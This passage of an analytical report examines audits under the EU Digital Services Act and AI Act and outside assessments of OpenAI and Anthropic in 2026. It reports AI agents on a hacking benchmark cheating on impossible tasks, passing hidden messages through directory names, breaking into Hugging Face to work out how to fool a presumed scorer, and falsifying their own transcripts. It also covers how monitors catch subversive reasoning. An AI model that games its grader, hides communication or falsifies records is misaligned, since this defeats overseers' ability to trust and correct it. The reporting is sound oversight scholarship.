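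The type of firm therefore explains only part of the problem. The rest comes from letting the platform define the criterion it is audited against, and the Commission could change that. In July 2025 it issued guidelines on protecting minors, and KPMG expects auditors to use them as their main benchmark for that duty. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the third round of audits, for 2025 and 2026, also covers the code of conduct on disinformation. This gives auditors more to check, but it will improve the audits only if the code's commitments are specific.

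### Leaving out the duties under investigation

In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was already investigating them. An industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach, reasoning that the Commission might have evidence that the auditor had not seen. Terzis and colleagues had predicted that auditors would use the right to leave things out, but they expected auditors to give the difficulty of the questions as their excuse.

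Holznagel finds no basis in the law for these gaps. EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully, so missing documents do not explain them. An auditor can never rule out that somebody else knows more, so if that possibility justified giving no opinion, she could never give one. The firms' worry that they might be liable if the Commission later disagreed is easier to understand, but withholding an opinion leaves the public without an audit of the duties most in doubt.

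FTI ignored the recommendation and criticised X on duties under investigation. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the same investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its conclusions on those duties. The DSA allows a platform to change auditors, and regular changes can protect independence, so the switch alone does not prove that X wanted a less critical auditor. But X could predict from the group's published position that BDO would be less critical.

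The audits have been of some use to regulators. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, reports that the Commission and national authorities searched the first risk assessments and audits for recurring risks. Evidence of an effect on the platforms is harder to find. The civil society group EPD compared the platforms' first two sets of risk assessments and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

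### When a provider may assess itself under the AI Act

The AI Act's procedure comes from product safety law. Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the EU market. The assessment must establish that the provider manages quality properly, has technical documents showing compliance with the Act's requirements, and has a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The provider may then put the CE mark on the system, as manufacturers do with toys.

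Who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system:

| Type of AI | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems that the Act permits | The provider, if it follows published standards, and otherwise an outside body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit, education and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and machinery | An outside body, under the safety law for that product |
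| General-purpose models | Nobody, because conformity assessment does not apply to them |

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for ranking tools but lets vendors assess whether their own tools meet them. New York City requires an outside auditor for such tools, though it does not set a standard they must meet. The EU's data protection authorities asked for outside assessment while legislators were drafting the Act, but the legislators did not require it for these tools.

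The criteria are also vague. A high-risk system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its remaining risks must be "acceptable". Private European standards bodies are supposed to turn these words into technical standards, and a provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply. When Kaminski and Selbst wrote, the standards were unfinished. Without a standard to follow, a provider of a biometric system has to have an outside body assess it.

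Some providers can avoid the assessment by declaring that their system is not high-risk. The Act allows this even in a listed field such as hiring, if the system only does something minor like preparing files for a human decision. Nobody checks this declaration beforehand, though the provider has to document it and register the system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants on their personal data would probably not qualify.

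The main safeguard comes after the sale, when national authorities can demand the documents and the training data, and order a provider to repair or recall a system. Fines for breaking many of the Act's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. This gives an honest vendor a good reason to assess itself carefully. But the authorities need some reason to investigate, and a rejected applicant can give them little, because the documents are available to officials and not the public. She may complain to an authority, but the Act gives her no right to sue.

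### General-purpose models and the timetable

The drafters added rules for general-purpose models late, after ChatGPT appeared. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and can run its own evaluations of their models.

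A voluntary code of practice, approved by the Commission in August 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign it commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic while there are so few experts, but it relaxes the rule whenever evaluators are scarce. These evaluations are not audits, because the outsider need not judge whether the developer has complied with the Act.

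The Act's duties begin at different times. As of December 2026, its bans on certain uses of AI and its duties for developers of general-purpose models are in force, and the Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices do not apply yet, because the original timetable starts them in August 2027.

The duties for listed uses such as hiring were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them until December 2027 at the latest, and those for products until August 2028. The Commission cannot change the dates alone, so a hiring vendor may rely on the later date only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have adopted it. Otherwise, the vendor has needed a conformity assessment since August 2026. The Commission also proposed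 to remove the duty to register a system that its provider has declared not to be high-risk, which would make such declarations harder for outsiders to find.

### Turning a legal requirement into a test

Without finished standards, someone has to work out what the Act's general terms mean for a particular machine. *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) does this for robots that clean ventilation systems in European hospitals, translating duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into audit criteria. The robots use reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error, and it is hard to tell from the resulting program why a robot makes a particular movement.

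For example, the Act requires the provider to design a system so that people can oversee it. For a cleaning robot, this might mean that a technician must be able to stop it. An auditor cannot test that until somebody specifies how fast and how reliably the robot must stop. The criterion might be that it stops within one second of the command at least 99% of the time, in the kinds of duct that hospitals have.

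The maker then runs 10,000 emergency stops in a simulator without a failure. If the simulator were a perfect copy of a hospital, this would show with 95% confidence that the robot fails in less than 0.03% of emergency stops. But real ducts contain dust, bends and metal that blocks radio signals. Lucaj and colleagues call the difference between simulated and real conditions the "Sim2Real gap", and conclude that evidence from simulation does not guarantee real-world safety.

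The auditor therefore also needs trials in real ducts. If the robot stops correctly in 60 out of 60 trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%, so she cannot yet conclude that it meets the criterion. She would need about 300 trials without a failure. The simulator can still show her which bends and speeds are most likely to cause trouble, so that she can include them in the real trials.

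Responsibility is also divided between the maker and the hospital. The maker has to explain in its instructions how much supervision the robot needs, and the hospital has to follow those instructions and assign a trained person to supervise the robot. If the hospital lets the robot clean overnight with nobody on duty, a working stop button may not protect anyone because nobody is there to press it. An audit of the maker alone would miss this, so the auditor should also check the hospital's staffing and ask a technician to stop the robot during an ordinary shift.

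## What outside assessors of AI companies saw in 2026

No law in force in Europe or the United States requires an independent audit of frontier models, so outsiders examine them by invitation, on terms they negotiate with the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic issued several invitations in 2026 and gave the outsiders far more access than ordinary users have.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills. The Decoder reported that METR responded by calling for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what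 the three investigators learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

The agreement limited the researchers to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The researchers were not to investigate whether the incident fitted a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. OpenAI also chose the dates to be covered, which excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

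About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This meant nobody could change the model's task or prompt to see whether it still misbehaved. The investigators did receive extensive data, including transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

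The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. By its authors' estimate, 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave each other messages in the directory names of a shared software store. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

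Within hours the agents could work out the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw, so they began looking for a way to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

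According to earlier reports, the agents had set out to steal the answers. A company that believed those reports might try to prevent a repeat by guarding its answers more closely, but keep giving its agents impossible tasks.

The investigators needed three visits to get this far. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 280 transcripts that its staff had selected. After that visit, the investigators reported that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back. On the second visit, they took a random sample of messages from the board and found that most of the agents that had written them were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

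For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which the investigators already had. This time they could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection. They concluded that the collection accounted for "well over 95%" of the activity, which is a slight overstatement because the sample's margin of error extends down to about 95%. Accountants test for missing records in a similar way when they pick a delivery note and look for the matching entry in the books. The test would not have exposed anything missing from both the messages and the transcripts, because OpenAI supplied both.

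The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified their own transcripts. An agent could appear to run one command while running another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one such falsification. All the examples they found were small tests of the technique. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the report would not have mentioned the falsifications.

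Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had AI agents read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI. A model from another company would have been safer, though OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

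OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. They state that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version. The investigators also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI.

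In a footnote, they acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Refusing payment does not remove this pressure, which is much like that on a contracted auditor who hopes for another fee next year.

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company admitted it did not learn of the breach until about a week later. OpenAI said it had since improved its monitoring and the isolation of models during tests. The outside investigators had not seen this account before publication and had agreed not to assess the repairs, so their work does not show whether the repairs are adequate. The breach also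 did not trigger California's reporting duty. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* explains that SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to study a different question: how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The concern is that AI that helps build better AI could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. That is roughly 140 days of work, compared with 18 on OpenAI's premises. METR interviewed staff about fifteen times and took no payment, although it had free use of Anthropic's models.

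METR also saw data that companies normally guard closely, including figures on the computing power used in each area of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter article about the prospect of AI improving itself.

METR's main measure was an index of model capabilities that Anthropic calculates from benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

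METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The exact wording of any threshold therefore matters. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one. The company would have crossed a threshold set at twice the old rate if the threshold counted every cause of faster progress, but not if it counted only AI.

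METR compared its evidence with Anthropic's public statements. In a risk report published in August, the company had written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

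Anthropic's statement may well have been true. But the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the real figure was above or below two, and readers of the public version could not tell how close it was to two. Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face breach, went further in November. She wrote that, on her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz). The two statements are compatible because the review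 covers the models of mid-July, but if AI progress has doubled in speed, the review's findings were already rather old by November.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on it. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The company said it wanted to protect confidential details that might speed up its competitors.

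This reason is plausible, since details of how Anthropic trains its models would help competitors, and speeding them up could itself be dangerous. But the public cannot check whether each redaction was necessary. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. A permanent oversight body with the right to read unredacted reports would be better, because it could check every assessor's work, not only the reports that attract attention.

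The assessment does not show that Anthropic would be as open if the news were bad. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may be pleased to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. The finding also supported the September call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down.

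Anthropic continued to invite METR after a critical review. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Three months later, METR's staff were working inside the company. The review may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to invite them, though the timing alone does not prove it.

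### Does OpenAI have embedded evaluators?

METR's assessment of Anthropic had an end date, whereas an embedded evaluator would stay and could notice problems that nobody had thought to put in a contract. Anthropic pledged to have independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on September 12 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms.

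Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke models into subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI's staff used them.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Some of these claims would be easier for Apollo to establish than others. It could test the fourth by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the monitors catch. The third is much harder because one overlooked attempt would make it false, so Apollo would need almost complete records of how staff used the models. The Hugging Face investigation showed that a company's first selection of transcripts can omit most of what happened, and that agents may falsify the records. The second claim also depends on whether the models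 recognise that they are being tested.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, where it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. It has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models to help monitor and debug training, and the main readers of its analysis will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, which may well make the models safer but is not an independent check on them.

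Apollo has better publication terms than the Hugging Face investigators had. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and will list the questions it could not assess.

The rule about conversations with staff is more worrying. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to attest. This protects the company from an employee's mistake. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager pressed her to ignore an alarm, and there is no written record. If OpenAI refused to attest to this, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, even though an evaluator inside the company is well placed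 to discover this kind of pressure.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says assessors will get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. It presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for an external assessment of a company's controls but does not require employee-level access.

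In the first phase, Apollo will start with selected models and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training), and METR with a single training run. Few employees can look at everything either, but an employee who hears about a problem in another team can usually ask about it. On these terms, the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept its pledge, though it could still do so in a later phase.

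Giving a few evaluators more access would still leave a need for others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* contrasts a small group of embedded evaluators, who have significant access, with a larger group of outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. Someone who works beside OpenAI's engineers for months may come to share their assumptions, and needs the company's goodwill to stay.

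### Were these audits?

None of these examinations has all five elements of an audit:

| Element | Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic assessment and review | OpenAI's embedded assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | None, only questions of fact | The company's own statements and threshold, in the review | Four claims for Apollo |
| Auditor | Unpaid, invited by OpenAI | Unpaid, invited by Anthropic | Four organisations that OpenAI chose |
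| Evidence | Most of the relevant transcripts, but no use of the main model | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Access that varies with the assessment |
| Conclusion | Public, with some redactions | Public, but most of the key evidence is secret | None yet |
| Consequence | Left to OpenAI | Left to Anthropic | Left to OpenAI |

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is the closest to an audit, because METR checked a public statement against private evidence and published its disagreement. Apollo's work could come equally close if Apollo reaches a verdict on each of the four claims.

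The Hugging Face investigation is more like an air accident investigation than an audit, because both kinds of investigation try to establish what happened, not whether somebody met a standard. Its lack of a criterion is therefore not a defect, but its lack of authority is. Official air accident investigators can follow the evidence beyond the crash and demand records that an airline would prefer to withhold. The investigation is also hard to place among the AALs. Its six days are shorter than the few weeks assumed even at AAL-1, but the investigators worked from OpenAI's internal logs, which an auditor would normally see only at AAL-2 or above.

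In every case, the company alone decides what to do about the findings. That would matter less if companies reliably acted on them.

### What companies do with the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that these evaluations matter. Stephen Casper, who also led the case against black-box audits, and three co-authors collected 449 reports on frontier AI that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 of the reports' 1,120 distinct findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own published frameworks.

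The researchers then searched for responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. To count, a response had to be a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings (86%).

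Companies may have fixed some of the 86% of problems for which the study found no response. The study would count a developer as not responding if it fixed a fault quietly or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of those 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57%, but the study would still have found 14%. Government testers have reported faults that developers repaired before release, so some quiet repairs do happen. As with New York's missing hiring audits, an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell what the company did.

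The strict definition makes sense if an evaluation is meant to provide assurance. A customer who reads that a model helps with cyberattacks, and then hears nothing more, has no reason to believe that anyone fixed the problem. Even when a company responds publicly, it is difficult to attribute its changes to an outside assessment. OpenAI announced changes after the Hugging Face breach, but the breach gave it strong reason to improve its monitoring whether or not three outside assessors had spent six days in its offices.

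Governments also did little in response to the findings, so evaluators cannot count on a regulator to act when a company does not. The study documented some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

The study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A duty to respond would be the easiest to introduce. The EU already imposes one on the largest online platforms after their yearly audits. If frontier developers had the same duty, they would have to say publicly which problems they had fixed and which they had decided not to fix, and the next evaluator could check whether the repairs worked.
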